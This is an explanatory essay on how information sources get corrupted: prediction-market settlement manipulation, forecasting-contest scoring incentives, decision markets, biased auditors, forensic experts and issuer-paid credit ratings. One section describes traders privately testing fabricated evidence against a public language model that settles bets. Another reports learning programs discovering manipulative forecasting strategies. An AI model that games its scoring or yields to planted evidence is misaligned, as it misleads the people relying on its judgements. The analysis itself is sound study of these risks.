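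Fabian's integrity protected his report. His reputation for accuracy would have protected it less, because a reporter earns that reputation by getting right the facts that readers care about, and a contract can depend on a detail that readers wouldn't notice was wrong. Changing one word would hardly have hurt his reputation, and it could have been worth hundreds of thousands of dollars to someone else.

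### Trading on a source's information

Someone who learns early what a source will report can make money without changing the report. In November 2026 the New York Times reported that researchers at Vanderbilt University had flagged a trader's large, profitable bets on the US Senate races in Nebraska and Michigan. The trader had placed the bets before the release of polls that favoured the candidates he or she had backed, including polls by the Times and Siena. The timing raised the question of whether someone had leaked the results.

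Abrams (2026), in *Onchain data casts doubt on insider-trading theory*, found that the trader had a long history of large, risky bets and may have staked $153,000 on the Nebraska race after its poll was already public. The trader placed the Michigan bet while the pollsters were still interviewing people. The trader also held the positions until election day, although someone who knew only that a favourable poll was coming could have sold as soon as it moved the price. Two experts who reviewed the analysis said the evidence did not strongly suggest foul play. Holding the positions does not rule out a leak, however, because an early look at a poll also helps to predict the election.

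Even if there had been a leak, the trader would not have corrupted the settlement, because the election, not the polls, settled the bets. Trading on a leak is unfair to the people on the other side of the bet and may be illegal. The US Department of Justice has charged a soldier with using classified information to bet on contracts about Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. But such trades tend to move the price towards the truth, whereas a false edit to a map makes the settlement wrong.

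An employee who bets on next week's map because he has seen a draft then has a stake in the draft staying as it is. That gives him a reason to ignore new information that would change the map.

### When traders decide the outcome

Chakraborty and Das, in *Trading On A Rigged Game*, modelled a market in which the traders help decide the outcome. In their model, Alice and Bob are taking a course, and each privately thinks it is good (1) or bad (0). Alice trades first on the course's rating, and Bob may then trade too. Afterwards both vote, and the contract pays the average of their votes, which is 0, 0.5 or 1. If Bob has not traded, he votes honestly.

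The price starts at 0.5. An automated dealer uses a proper scoring rule to pay each trader for improving the price as a forecast. With a Brier score, a trader earns the squared error of the price before their trade minus the squared error of the price after it.

Suppose Alice raises the price to 0.75 and plans to vote 1. If Bob also votes 1, the contract pays 1, so he can move the price to 1 and earn (1 − 0.75)² = 0.0625. If he votes 0, the contract pays 0.5, so he can move the price back to 0.5 and earn (0.75 − 0.5)², also 0.0625. If Alice had raised the price to 0.8, Bob would have earned 0.04 by agreeing and 0.09 by voting against her. She therefore stops at 0.75, the highest price at which he is willing to agree. She earns 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875, three times as much as Bob.

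Bob votes 1 in this case whatever he thinks of the course. Alice chooses the side she expects an honest Bob to favour, so the result may reflect a little of what she knows, but none of what he knows. The final price predicts the rating perfectly, even though the rating contains little information about the course. Someone who judged the market only by how well it predicted settlements would conclude that it was working very well.

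If Bob is likely enough to stay out of the market, Alice does better by forecasting honestly. Suppose she is sure he will not trade and thinks there is a 75% chance that he likes the course. She votes 1, expects an average vote of (1 + 0.75)/2 = 0.875, and sets the price there. An observer who knows the set-up can often work out her private opinion from her price, even when her vote does not match it. But with the same beliefs and this scoring rule, collusion replaces honest forecasting once the chance that Bob will trade exceeds about 5%, because the risk that he will vote against a high price then outweighs what she gains from a more accurate one.

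The model is an extreme case because each trader has half of the power over the outcome. When hundreds of people vote, each vote matters less, so voters have less reason to distort their votes. Chakraborty and Das point out that Augur, another prediction market, creates similar incentives because the people who vote on its outcomes can also bet on them. So does any system in which token holders can bet on the disputes they settle, and a few large holders can bring such a system close to the two-trader case.

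An earlier experiment with real students, *Instructor Rating Markets* (Chakraborty, Das and colleagues, 2013), found much less trouble. In autumn 2010, more than 200 students at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute traded in markets on how students would rate the instructors of ten classes. Prices contained significantly more information about future ratings than past ratings did, and most of that information came from students in the class concerned. The study found little evidence that raters tried to manipulate the result. But the students traded with play money to win prizes, so this is mainly evidence about low stakes. Banning raters from trading would have excluded the best-informed traders.

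### When the source is a market price

The best evidence of large-scale tampering comes from contracts that settle on the price of an asset. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, studied a Polymarket contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin ends a five-minute period at or above its starting price. The contract settles on a reference price that combines data from many exchanges. Someone who holds the contract can buy Bitcoin just before the deadline, push the reference price up to the starting price or higher, and collect the $1. This changes the outcome, whereas pushing up the price of the contract itself changes only the market's forecast.

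Even in a market as large as Bitcoin's, a small push for a few seconds is enough to change the outcome when the price is close to the line. In a typical five-minute period, people traded about 105,000 of the $1 contracts, compared with $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance, the largest exchange. After the contract launched on 12 February 2026, the imbalance between buying and selling on Binance in the last ten seconds of each period rose by about 50%. The increase was 3.9 times as large in the 6% or so of periods when the outcome was nearly a coin toss. In those periods, the price then reversed about a quarter of its last-second move within ten seconds, whereas a move caused by real news should have lasted.

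Dai and colleagues classed the tenth of periods with the most unusual last-second trading as manipulated. In ordinary periods, a side with a 90–100% chance just before the close lost 1% of the time. In periods classed as manipulated, it lost 34% of the time when the late trading went against it. This comparison alone is weaker evidence of manipulation than it looks, because a burst of trading for any reason can overturn a result. The late trading might also have come from dealers who had sold the contracts and were buying Bitcoin to protect themselves. But they would have had little to protect when one side was almost certain to win, and would have built up their positions gradually instead of in the last few seconds.

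The study identified 821 likely manipulators among roughly 243,000 accounts. Over two months, in the periods classed as manipulated, these accounts made $8.2 million and ordinary traders lost $7.6 million. The likely manipulators broke even the rest of the time. The researchers picked out these accounts by their profits, so some of them may have just been lucky.

A change in Polymarket's rules provided a better test. On 7 August it stopped settling on the price at a single instant and began using an average. A week later, it set that average to cover the final 60 seconds. Pushing the price for ten seconds now moves the settlement price only a sixth as much. Over the 79 days before the change, the same method had picked out 921 accounts that made $7.4 million in manipulated periods. Over the next 79 days, those accounts made $8,000. Accounts chosen for their past profits usually do worse later,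 and manipulators can open new ones, but neither fact explains why the last-second surge in Bitcoin trading also largely disappeared. Polymarket's longer, fifteen-minute contract provides similar evidence. When it settled on the same single-instant rule, the surge was about 7% instead of 50%, with no detectable effect on the price.

The bets may also have damaged the source for people who never placed one. Dealers in any market learn from orders, since a buyer may know something. Suppose 40% of orders come from people who know whether an asset's true value is high or low, and the rest are random. If the two values are equally likely beforehand, a purchase raises the probability of the high value from 50% to 70%. Now suppose a quarter of all orders come from a manipulator who always buys, and the rest are the same mixture as before. A purchase then raises the probability only to 62%. The model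 in the paper is more elaborate but works the same way. As late orders carry less information, everyone learns less about the asset's value from the price. Trading becomes easier, because dealers are less afraid of losing money to better-informed traders.

In the model, ordinary bettors lose even though the dealer in the contracts adds no visible charge. When someone buys a contract that pays if Bitcoin rises, Bitcoin dealers see the purchase and suspect that the buyer may try to push up Bitcoin's price. They therefore raise their prices less in response to later buying, which makes the contract less likely to pay. A manipulator can make up for this by pushing up the price, but an ordinary bettor who paid the same for the contract cannot.

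### Could a language model settle bets?

One proposed alternative to a vote is to have a language model read the contract and published evidence, then announce the result. A model holds no tokens, and nobody can intimidate it with threats. An exchange that fixes the model and its instructions before trading starts cannot choose a convenient interpretation afterwards.

Traders can still influence the evidence the model uses. The fabricated email in Fabian's case was an attempt to create evidence for one side, and anyone can publish a false article or a set of posts that seem to confirm one another. These can fool human voters too, but if the model and its instructions are public, a trader can test drafts in private until one produces the answer they want, and publish only that one. Keeping the model secret would make this harder, but traders would then have to trust the exchange not to pick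 a model that gives the answer the exchange wants.

A model also depends on the same sources people use. If it had applied a rule that any red shading counts, it would have accepted the false advance in Myrnohrad. To catch the error, the rules would have had to let it compare other maps and overrule the one in the contract. The same freedom would have helped in Paris, where nearby stations showed no jump. But that freedom makes settlements harder to predict and gives traders more sources worth influencing. In the mineral-deal contract, where public reporting showed no official agreement, a model that simply checked the news might well have done better than the vote.

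### How common is corruption?

No reliable figure exists for the share of corrupted settlements. The known cases are few relative to the size of the industry. Dai and colleagues report that trading on Kalshi and Polymarket reached about $24 billion in April 2026 alone. Their study does not estimate the share of corrupted settlements either. They classed a tenth of the five-minute periods as manipulated only because they chose to look at the top tenth.

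Polymarket's head of investigations said the company had looked into "dozens" of bets related to the 2026 midterm elections, according to NPR's *Polymarket has investigated 'dozens' of election-related cases* (2026). A person familiar with the cases said the company had referred at least two to the regulator. These cases concern insider trading as well as manipulation, so they cannot be used to count false settlements.

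A bet can settle wrongly without a dispute, so counting disputes would not solve the problem. Polymarket had already paid the winners of the Myrnohrad bet when the false advance disappeared from the map. The known cases came to light because people could compare the source with something else, such as other weather stations, or because the target went public. Users have pointed to an earlier ISW map that showed Russian forces holding a railway in the city of Kupiansk just before another bet settled, although rival maps did not show this. That could have been tampering or an honest difference of judgement, and Responsible Statecraft noted that it is especially hard to know where the front line is. A reporter who quietly accepted money to change one word would leave even less evidence.

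Most settlements are probably correct, because most outcomes are clear and would be expensive to fake. Changing the result of a national election costs far more than warming a thermometer. But a trader can learn little about the risk in any one contract from an average across all of them. That risk is highest when the outcome is close, when a brief false reading is enough to settle the bet, and when one person can influence the source for little money.

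## When do good forecasters stop saying what they believe?

Good forecasters stop saying what they believe when reporting a different number benefits them more. This can happen when a contest rewards only the top few, when a forecaster profits from what people do after reading the forecast, or when the forecast affects which event the scorer checks. In all these cases, the forecast or market price is itself the information source, because newspapers quote it and officials act on it. A proper scoring rule protects such a source only if forecasters care about nothing except their expected score and their forecasts don't change what happens.

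### Prizes for the top few

Suppose eleven people forecast whether a surveyor will report damp, and the most accurate wins a prize. All eleven believe the chance is 70%, and ten of them submit that figure. If the eleventh also submits 70%, everyone ties and her expected share of the prize is about 9%. If she submits 71%, she is closest whenever the surveyor reports damp, so she has a 70% chance of winning the whole prize. The exaggeration worsens her expected Brier score by only 0.0001.

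Her rivals can reason the same way, so the reports won't stay at 71%. In one stable outcome, eight people report 100% and three report 0%. Switching sides would lower a person's expected share of the prize from 8.75% to 7.5% for each of the eight, and from 10% to 7.8% for each of the three. Anyone who honestly reports 70% is never the closest and wins nothing. The eleven reports still average 73%, close to what they all believe, but you couldn't learn that belief from any single report.

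Forecasters have less incentive to distort their forecasts in contests with more questions, but the incentive is still large in short ones. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a five-question contest in which one forecaster knew the exact probability of every answer and faced 30 rivals. When this forecaster reported honestly, they finished in the top three 13.5% of the time, not far above the 9.7% expected from luck alone. Distorting one forecast raised the figure to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. Distorting one forecast helped much less when the contest had about ten questions.

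### Faults in the scoring

Sempere and Lawsen also found that Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, used a scoring rule that was not proper. It averaged a forecaster's daily Brier scores over the time a question stayed open. Take a question with a 10% chance of closing with a "yes" after two weeks, and otherwise certain to close with a "no" after a year. A forecast for the first two weeks makes up the whole score if the event happens, but only 2/52 of it if the event doesn't. For an early report *p*, the expected penalty is

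0.1(1 − *p*)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × *p*²,

which is lowest when *p* is about 74%. Someone who believes 10% should therefore report 74% for two weeks and then drop to zero. The remedy is to weight each day by the question's scheduled length, so that two weeks count for 2/52 in either case.

Good Judgment, the company behind the site, told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the flaw. It had pointed it out during the US government tournament that made the company well known, but the other participants voted to keep the rule. Its in-house platform for professional forecasters uses a proper scoring rule. On the public site, forecasts that Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021 started out far too high, which is the pattern the flawed rule rewards. Sempere and Lawsen doubt that anyone did this on purpose. Forecasters who treat their scores as feedback can drift towards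 forecasts that score well.

Even a proper scoring rule can distort which questions people answer. A forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.09 should expect to worsen that average by answering any question whose true probability is between 10% and 90%, even if she knows the probability exactly. If a site instead adds up how far each person beats the others, forecasters can gain points by copying the crowd's average forecast on every question, because the penalty for that forecast is never larger than the average of everyone's penalties. People who copy the crowd rarely return to update their forecasts, so the crowd's average responds slowly to news.

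Ranking also discourages people from sharing what they know, because rivals can use it. On Metaculus, another forecasting site, nine of the top ten forecasters had commented on 21% or fewer of the questions they answered. One top-ten forecaster admitted to commenting less over time, especially in tournaments with cash prizes, after realising it was better not to share.

### Can a contest reward honesty?

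One solution is a lottery in which forecasters with better scores get more tickets. If the number of tickets rises in step with a proper score, forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. But the best forecaster will often lose the draw, and a lottery needs far more questions than an ordinary contest to identify the best forecaster in a large field. Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, know of no major competition that has used such a lottery.

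WOMAC ("Wisdom of the Most Accurate Crowd") is a proposed scoring method meant to reduce the effect of luck on forecasters' scores. Suppose an event has a 5% chance and happens anyway. A forecaster who reported 6% was close to the true probability but gets a Brier penalty of 0.88. WOMAC ranks everyone else by how well they predicted real outcomes, averages the forecasts of the best few per cent, and scores her against that average. If that average is 4%, her penalty is 0.0004.

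Srinivasan and colleagues tested WOMAC on two past competitions, one with 1,683 forecasters and 50 questions and one with 304 forecasters and 58 questions. In both, forecasters' WOMAC scores on some questions predicted their ordinary accuracy on other questions better than their ordinary scores did. This is good evidence that WOMAC identifies skill with fewer questions. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell from old data whether it would make forecasters more honest. They proved that, under assumptions about how forecasters' errors are distributed, honesty is an equilibrium when a contest scores people against the true probability, but they have no such proof for WOMAC.

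There is reason to doubt that one exists in general. Suppose a forecaster has private information that puts an event at 90%, and she expects her best rivals' forecasts to average 30%. If she is scored against the outcome, she expects a penalty of 0.09 for reporting 90% and 0.45 for reporting 30%. If she is scored against her rivals, she expects penalties of 0.36 and close to zero, respectively. Srinivasan and colleagues think forecasters are unlikely to start guessing one another's reports, because the method selects rivals by their accuracy on real events. But a rival with an excellent record may still lack her private information. The forecasters in the Foretold experiment had the same problem when they thought Elizabeth Van Nostrand was wrong.

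### When a forecaster profits from the decision

Some forecasters have more to gain from a decision based on the forecast than from a prize for accuracy. In *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, Chen, Gao and colleagues imagine that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs a prediction market on the next flu season and buys vaccine according to the final price. A vaccine maker may know a lot about flu, but it also sells more vaccine if the price ends high.

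In their model, a trader with such an interest, here the maker, trades first and another, say a hospital, trades last. Each has private evidence about the season. The model uses a logarithmic scoring rule, but the same logic holds in this example with a Brier score and invented numbers. Suppose the maker's evidence implies either a 60% or a 30% chance of a bad season. Misreporting by *d* costs the maker $10,000 × *d*² in expected trading profit. If the hospital believes the maker has seen the worrying evidence, the final price will be higher, and the extra sales are worth $2,500 to the maker.

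An honest report of 60% would convince nobody, because a maker with the reassuring evidence could also report 60%, at a cost of $900, and collect the $2,500. Reporting 80% would cost that maker the full $2,500, so it would gain nothing by bluffing. A maker with the worrying evidence can report 80% at a cost of only $400, so it exaggerates, and the hospital correctly infers what the maker has seen. The hospital then moves the price to the level that its own evidence and the maker's together justify, which gives the CDC an accurate final price.

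This depends on the hospital knowing that the maker has a stake. If the first trader might be disinterested, a vaccine maker with reassuring evidence can report 60% and pass for a disinterested trader with worrying evidence, who would honestly report that figure. Chen and colleagues prove that whenever such a bluff is worth its cost, the final price must lose some information.

In this model, making traders disclose their interests protects the price. But the model has only two traders, who trade once each, and the hospital knows exactly how much the maker stands to gain. Even when the stake is known, the price can fail to reflect the maker's evidence if exaggerating is worth so much more to a maker with reassuring evidence that it would outbid one with worrying evidence. And when the price could reflect honest evidence, the traders may still settle into a pattern in which the maker reports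 the same number whatever it has seen.

### How long does a false price last?

Someone who wants to influence a decision through a market price needs the false price to last until somebody acts on it. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested how long such a price might last by placing bets on Manifold, where people trade in a play currency that they could, at the time, turn into donations to charity. In each of 817 markets, which had an average of 27 traders, they chose at random whether to raise the price by five percentage points, lower it by five, or leave it alone. No bet cost more than about $2.

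The gap between the raised and lowered markets started at ten points. It was 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days, so other traders had undone less than half of the change in two months. Prices recovered faster in markets with more traders, where 33% of the change was undone in a week, compared with 17% in the rest. In markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus, 47% was undone, compared with 23% in the others. Neither difference was statistically significant by the usual standard, but both fit the researchers' explanation that traders treat the price as evidence, so a false price changes what they believe unless they have other information.

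Dai and colleagues note that most earlier research had concluded that manipulation need not make prices less accurate. In Camerer's 1998 experiment with bets on horse races, for instance, the effect disappeared within about 20 minutes. But Camerer cancelled the bets before each race, and regular racegoers probably agree more closely on what the odds should be. Rasooly and Rozzi ran a follow-up with 110 markets in a currency that traders could exchange for dollars. They moved prices by four points, and part of the gap remained after six days, so play money does not explain the Manifold result.

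Prices look harder to distort in computer simulations. Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, simulated 100 well-informed traders and one rich trader who always valued the contract ten points too high. The rich trader needed about 40% of all the money in the market to cause a meaningful error. Their algebra shows that once the price settles, its error equals the rich trader's share of the money times the size of that trader's mistake. With 40% of the money and a ten-point mistake, the price is off by four points. The error took longer to fade when the other traders were slow to change their minds or followed the price very closely.

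The two studies differ mainly in what the other traders know. In the simulation, all the traders except the rich one keep receiving new, fairly accurate evidence, so these traders can tell when the price is wrong. Many people on Manifold may have had little evidence apart from the price. The simulation's 40% is therefore a poor guide to small markets.

Manipulators can also supply false evidence instead of trading. Sempere and Lawsen recount that in 2017 an unknown pollster called Delphi Analytica published a poll in which the singer Kid Rock led Michigan senator Debbie Stabenow. A contract on her re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before ending the day at 70. A political scientist suspected that the people behind the poll wanted attention and perhaps a trading profit, but the pollster denied trying to move the market.

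### Do manipulators pay for better prices?

Defenders of prediction markets reply that a manipulator subsidises informed traders. Someone who pushes a price away from its proper value sells contracts for too little or buys them for too much, and loses money to whoever corrects the price. The prospect of that profit gives people a reason to research the question, so the market may end up with more informed traders than it would otherwise have had. Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea argued in 2009 that a manipulator can even make a market more accurate in this way. In the simulation by Smart and colleagues, well-informed traders did profit from the rich trader's error.

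The Manifold experiment does not refute this argument, but it suggests that the subsidy has to be large enough to be worth someone's time. Suppose a contract is worth 50 cents and a manipulator spends $2 pushing it to 55. That buys about four contracts at an average of 52.5 cents, so anyone who undoes the push can expect to earn at most about ten cents, which is too little for many people to research the question.

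Traders can earn more by correcting prices in larger markets. In *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) estimated from past trades that about $22,000 of net buying or selling accompanies a typical five-point move on Polymarket. By the same arithmetic, whoever reversed a push of that size from 50 to 55 cents would earn about $1,000. That might well attract an informed trader, but it is also roughly what the manipulator expects to lose, which is very little if a decision worth millions depends on the price.

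Manipulators who want publicity are less likely to succeed. In Ibrahim and Zaki's data, news articles quoted a market's odds within a week of only 1.4% of sharp price moves. The figure was 6.9% for the most prominent fifth of markets, but those cost about eleven times as much to move as the least prominent fifth. Dividing the cost of a move by its chance of a mention gives a cost of $0.7 million to $1 million per mention at every level of prominence. This overstates the real cost, because a trader who moves a price receives contracts and can sell them later. The moves also may not have caused the coverage, since the same news can move a price and interest a reporter.

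It is still unclear whether false prices last in the largest markets. The busier Manifold markets recovered faster, which supports the defenders' view. But Rasooly and Rozzi expect a manipulated price change of a given size to last longer in a very large market, because it costs more to reverse and looks more like the trade of someone with real information. The subsidy argument also assumes that the manipulator loses the bet, but someone who can tamper with the settlement may not lose. And if the CDC orders its vaccine while the price is wrong, a later correction comes too late to inform that order.

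### When the forecast changes what happens

A forecaster with no prize to win and nothing to sell can still have a reason to mislead if the forecast affects the outcome. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of an intensive-care unit that provides extra care when a patient's predicted risk of death is above 70%. Some patients have a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it. If the forecaster reports 90%, the patient gets the care and will probably live, and the expected Brier penalty is 0.65. If the forecaster reports exactly 70%, the patient gets no extra care and will probably die, but the expected penalty is 0.13, the lowest possible for any report.

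One possible remedy is a *decision market*, in which traders make a separate forecast for each possible action and the organiser picks the action with the best forecast. But Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that if the organiser always picks this way, no scoring rule that treats all actions and outcomes alike can guarantee honest advice.

Suppose the owner of a damp house can choose between two treatments. Treatment A has a 50% chance of working and treatment B has a 25% chance. An adviser knows this and will be penalized by the Brier score of the forecast for whichever treatment the owner chooses. If the adviser reports both chances honestly, the owner chooses A and the expected penalty is 0.25. If the adviser is honest about B but claims that A has only a 20% chance, the owner chooses B, so the false forecast for A is never tested. The expected penalty falls to 0.1875, because an outcome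 with a 25% chance is easier to predict than one with a 50% chance.

Learning programs can find this strategy on their own. In simulations for *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022), a single program trained on such scores learned different strategies depending on its starting settings. Some were honest, and others resembled the manipulation that Othman and Sandholm predicted.

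One way to keep forecasts honest is to choose partly at random. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) restates a 2011 theorem by Yiling Chen and other researchers: a decision market rewards only honest forecasts if and only if every action has some chance of being chosen. Suppose the owner chooses the treatment that looks better 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time. The owner also divides each penalty by the probability of the choice that led to it, so a penalty after the rarer choice is multiplied by 20. The adviser's expected penalty is then the sum of the penalties for both forecasts, whichever treatment looks better, so the adviser gains nothing by steering the owner. But the owner has to choose the worse treatment one time in 20, and an intensive-care unit would have to withhold care at random from patients who need it. *Eliciting Social Knowledge*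 finds that a fixed rule can also work, under certain conditions, if several people report simultaneously without knowing one another's reports, because none of them can then be sure what the decision will be. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) points out that random choice does not help when an adviser cares about the decision for its own sake.

Hudson's solution is to hire two advisers and score each by how far they beat the other. An easy question no longer helps either of them, because it is equally easy for the rival. The owner uses the more favourable of the two forecasts for each treatment, then picks the better treatment. If one adviser claims that A has a 20% chance while the other honestly reports 50%, the owner still chooses A, and the liar's penalty is 0.09 larger than the rival's. If both lie about A, either can gain 0.09 by switching to the truth. Hudson proves that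 the owner takes the best action in every equilibrium, without having to choose at random or put a value on each possible outcome. The advisers have a weaker incentive to be accurate about options the owner rejects.

Hudson also tested the idea by training small neural networks in an artificial setting with eight actions and eight outcomes. Networks trained to beat a rival set of forecasts were more accurate and led to better decisions than networks trained on ordinary scores. The same training removed most of the manipulation from networks that had already learned it.

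The proof assumes that both advisers know the true probabilities. When they don't, an adviser can again gain by steering the owner's choice. Suppose both know that A has a 50% chance, but only one knows that B has a 45% chance and the other thinks it is 10%. If the better-informed adviser is honest, the owner chooses A and the advisers tie. If that adviser claims 51% for B, the owner chooses B and the adviser outscores the rival by about 0.12. Hudson's networks still did well when their forecasts differed slightly, but Hudson lists unequal information as future work. The proof also assumes that the advisers care only about their scores. If the company that sells treatment B pays both of them, both may lie about A, and neither has much reason to expose the other.

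## Do experts judge differently when an interested party pays?

Experts tend to favour whoever hires them, even when their fee doesn't depend on the verdict. In the Indian state of Gujarat, auditors chosen and paid by factories often reported illegal pollution as legal, and did this much less often when someone else chose and paid them. Psychologists scored the same offenders as more dangerous when they believed they were working for the prosecution. The evidence on credit ratings is more mixed. One agency's ratings rose when it began charging the companies it rated, but the ratings may also have become better at predicting default. The threat of punishment can deter experts from reporting figures they know to be false, but it can't deter a bias they haven't noticed.

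### Auditors who reported what factories wanted

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered heavily polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory hired a private auditor, who was supposed to visit three times, measure the pollution and report to the state regulator. The regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports, and no audit firm could work for the same factory more than three years in a row. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

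In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year trial with the regulator, covering all 473 factories that qualified for these audits in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities. About half stayed under the old system. For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

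Near the end of the trial, the colleges also checked some factories under the old system, where auditors did not expect it. Auditors had reported about 85% of those factories' readings as within the legal limits, but the colleges found that only 56% were. For soot and dust from boilers, auditors reported 73% of factories at between 75% and 100% of the limit. The colleges found 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. They also found more very clean factories than the auditors had reported. An auditor who invents a reading has reason to choose one that is legal but unremarkable, which makes clean and dirty factories look alike.

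The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors still put 39% of factories just under the soot limit, compared with 14% in the checks. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the factories that had not hired them. The improvement therefore came from changing the auditors' incentives rather than from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

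Factories in the reformed group also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of that figure, and capping the top 1% of readings lowers it to 0.11. The reduction came almost entirely from the worst polluters, probably because the regulator rarely punished small violations severely. It threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was below one and a half times the limit. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed.

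The reform removed most of the gain from a false report and raised the expected penalty. The trial tested only the whole package, so we can't tell how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If factories still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still win business, even with some checks. If auditors earned more but nobody checked their work, they could take the extra money and keep inventing readings. When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution in the reformed group rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the comparison group. That suggests the bonus helped, although the researchers did not assign it at random. They also warn that the benefits could shrink over time if the checkers began colluding with the auditors.

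### Experts who didn't notice they were taking sides

Forensic psychologists, who assess offenders for the courts, can favour the side that hired them while believing they are objective, unlike an auditor who knowingly invents a reading. Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and two colleagues tested this in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, they offered 118 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in two common tests of how dangerous an offender is. In return, the experts agreed to come back and score case files for $100 each.

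When 108 of the experts returned three weeks later, a lawyer told half of them that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defence. He spoke for 15 minutes in terms that suited the side he claimed to work for. The legal case was invented, but all the experts scored the same three main files, which came from real cases. Only four guessed that they were in an experiment.

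On a checklist for psychopathy, where a score of 30 or more usually signals danger, the prosecution's experts scored all three offenders about three points higher on average than the defence's experts did. When the researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher in 29% of pairs. Ordinary disagreement should produce such a gap in fewer than 3%. The bias was smaller on the other test, which is more standardised and leaves less room for judgement.

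The experts earned $100 a file whatever scores they gave. Some may have hoped for more work, but none stood to gain anything definite from a score that favored their side. A flat fee is therefore not enough to make an expert neutral. The experiment can't separate the effect of belonging to a side from the effect of what the lawyer said, and in real cases the two usually occur together. Not every expert showed a bias, as Murrie told the Association for Psychological Science in *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*.

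When the researchers sent the participants their results, most still thought the problem lay with other people. Experts in public jobs suspected those in private practice, and older and younger experts suspected each other. Surveys described in *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* found the same pattern. The experts surveyed named willpower and introspection as possible remedies, but these are little help to someone who believes there is nothing to correct.

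Real courts have a selection effect that the experiment removed by assigning sides at random. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty. About 9% would take death-penalty cases for the defence but not for the prosecution, and this group tended to oppose the death penalty most strongly. Nobody would work only for the prosecution. Another 20% refused all such cases, and they also opposed the death penalty more than the 68% who would work for either side. The pool of available experts can therefore be skewed before any lawyer chooses an expert or tries to persuade one.

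Later experiments have had mixed results. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) reviews two earlier projects in which mock experts judged whether a witness was credible. One found that letters from the defence or the prosecution biased the experts, but the other used the same letters and found no bias. In two Canadian studies of real cases, psychopathy scores varied with the side that had hired the expert, though such studies can't rule out that each side chose experts likely to favour it.

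In an experiment, Otzipka and Volbert gave 159 people in Germany the same ambiguous account of alleged child abuse. Those working for the alleged victim's lawyer rated the allegation about 27 out of 100 for credibility, and those working for the defence rated it about 20. The differences between groups fell just short of statistical significance. However, when participants listed the evidence that had most influenced them, those working for the defence chose significantly more evidence against the allegation. A structured method that made participants compare each piece of evidence with several explanations had no detectable effect on either result. More than half of the participants were students, and the sample was smaller than planned, so the lack of a significant difference in ratings is weak evidence that practising experts would give unbiased ratings.

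The clarity of the evidence may explain some of the disagreement. In a 2016 experiment by McAuliff and Arter, which Otzipka and Volbert also review, experts mainly took sides when the evidence was ambiguous.

### Do ratings tell investors less when the issuer pays?

A credit rating is a grade for how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, and it affects the interest the borrower pays. John Moody published the first ones in 1909 in a book he sold to investors. *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2024) found that these ratings changed bond prices because they gave investors new information, even though no regulation depended on them. Selling ratings to investors was difficult, according to the magazine *Financial History* (2015), because people who hadn't bought the book could get the ratings from people who had. Issuers, the companies that sell bonds, had a stronger reason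 to pay. Moody's began charging them in 1970, and its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974.

For four years, issuers paid Moody's while investors paid S&P, often for rating the same bond. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's ratings were higher until S&P also began charging issuers. S&P's ratings then rose until the difference disappeared. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. This rise saved an issuer about 0.1 percentage points of interest, or $51,000 a year.

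Jiang and colleagues found that ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or had lower credit quality. Investors therefore could not correct for the rise by subtracting the same amount from every rating, and a bond from a large or financially weak issuer could be rated above a safer one.

However, higher ratings can also be more accurate. An issuer that pays for a rating may share private information, such as its plans and forecasts, and some of it will be good news. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) studied the same switch and found that the agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to agencies paid by investors. The companies they rated more optimistically tended to earn higher profits later.

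Both sets of results can be right. S&P may have learned more from its new clients and also given the most valuable ones the benefit of the doubt. The switch clearly raised S&P's ratings, but the results do not show that investors were worse off overall.

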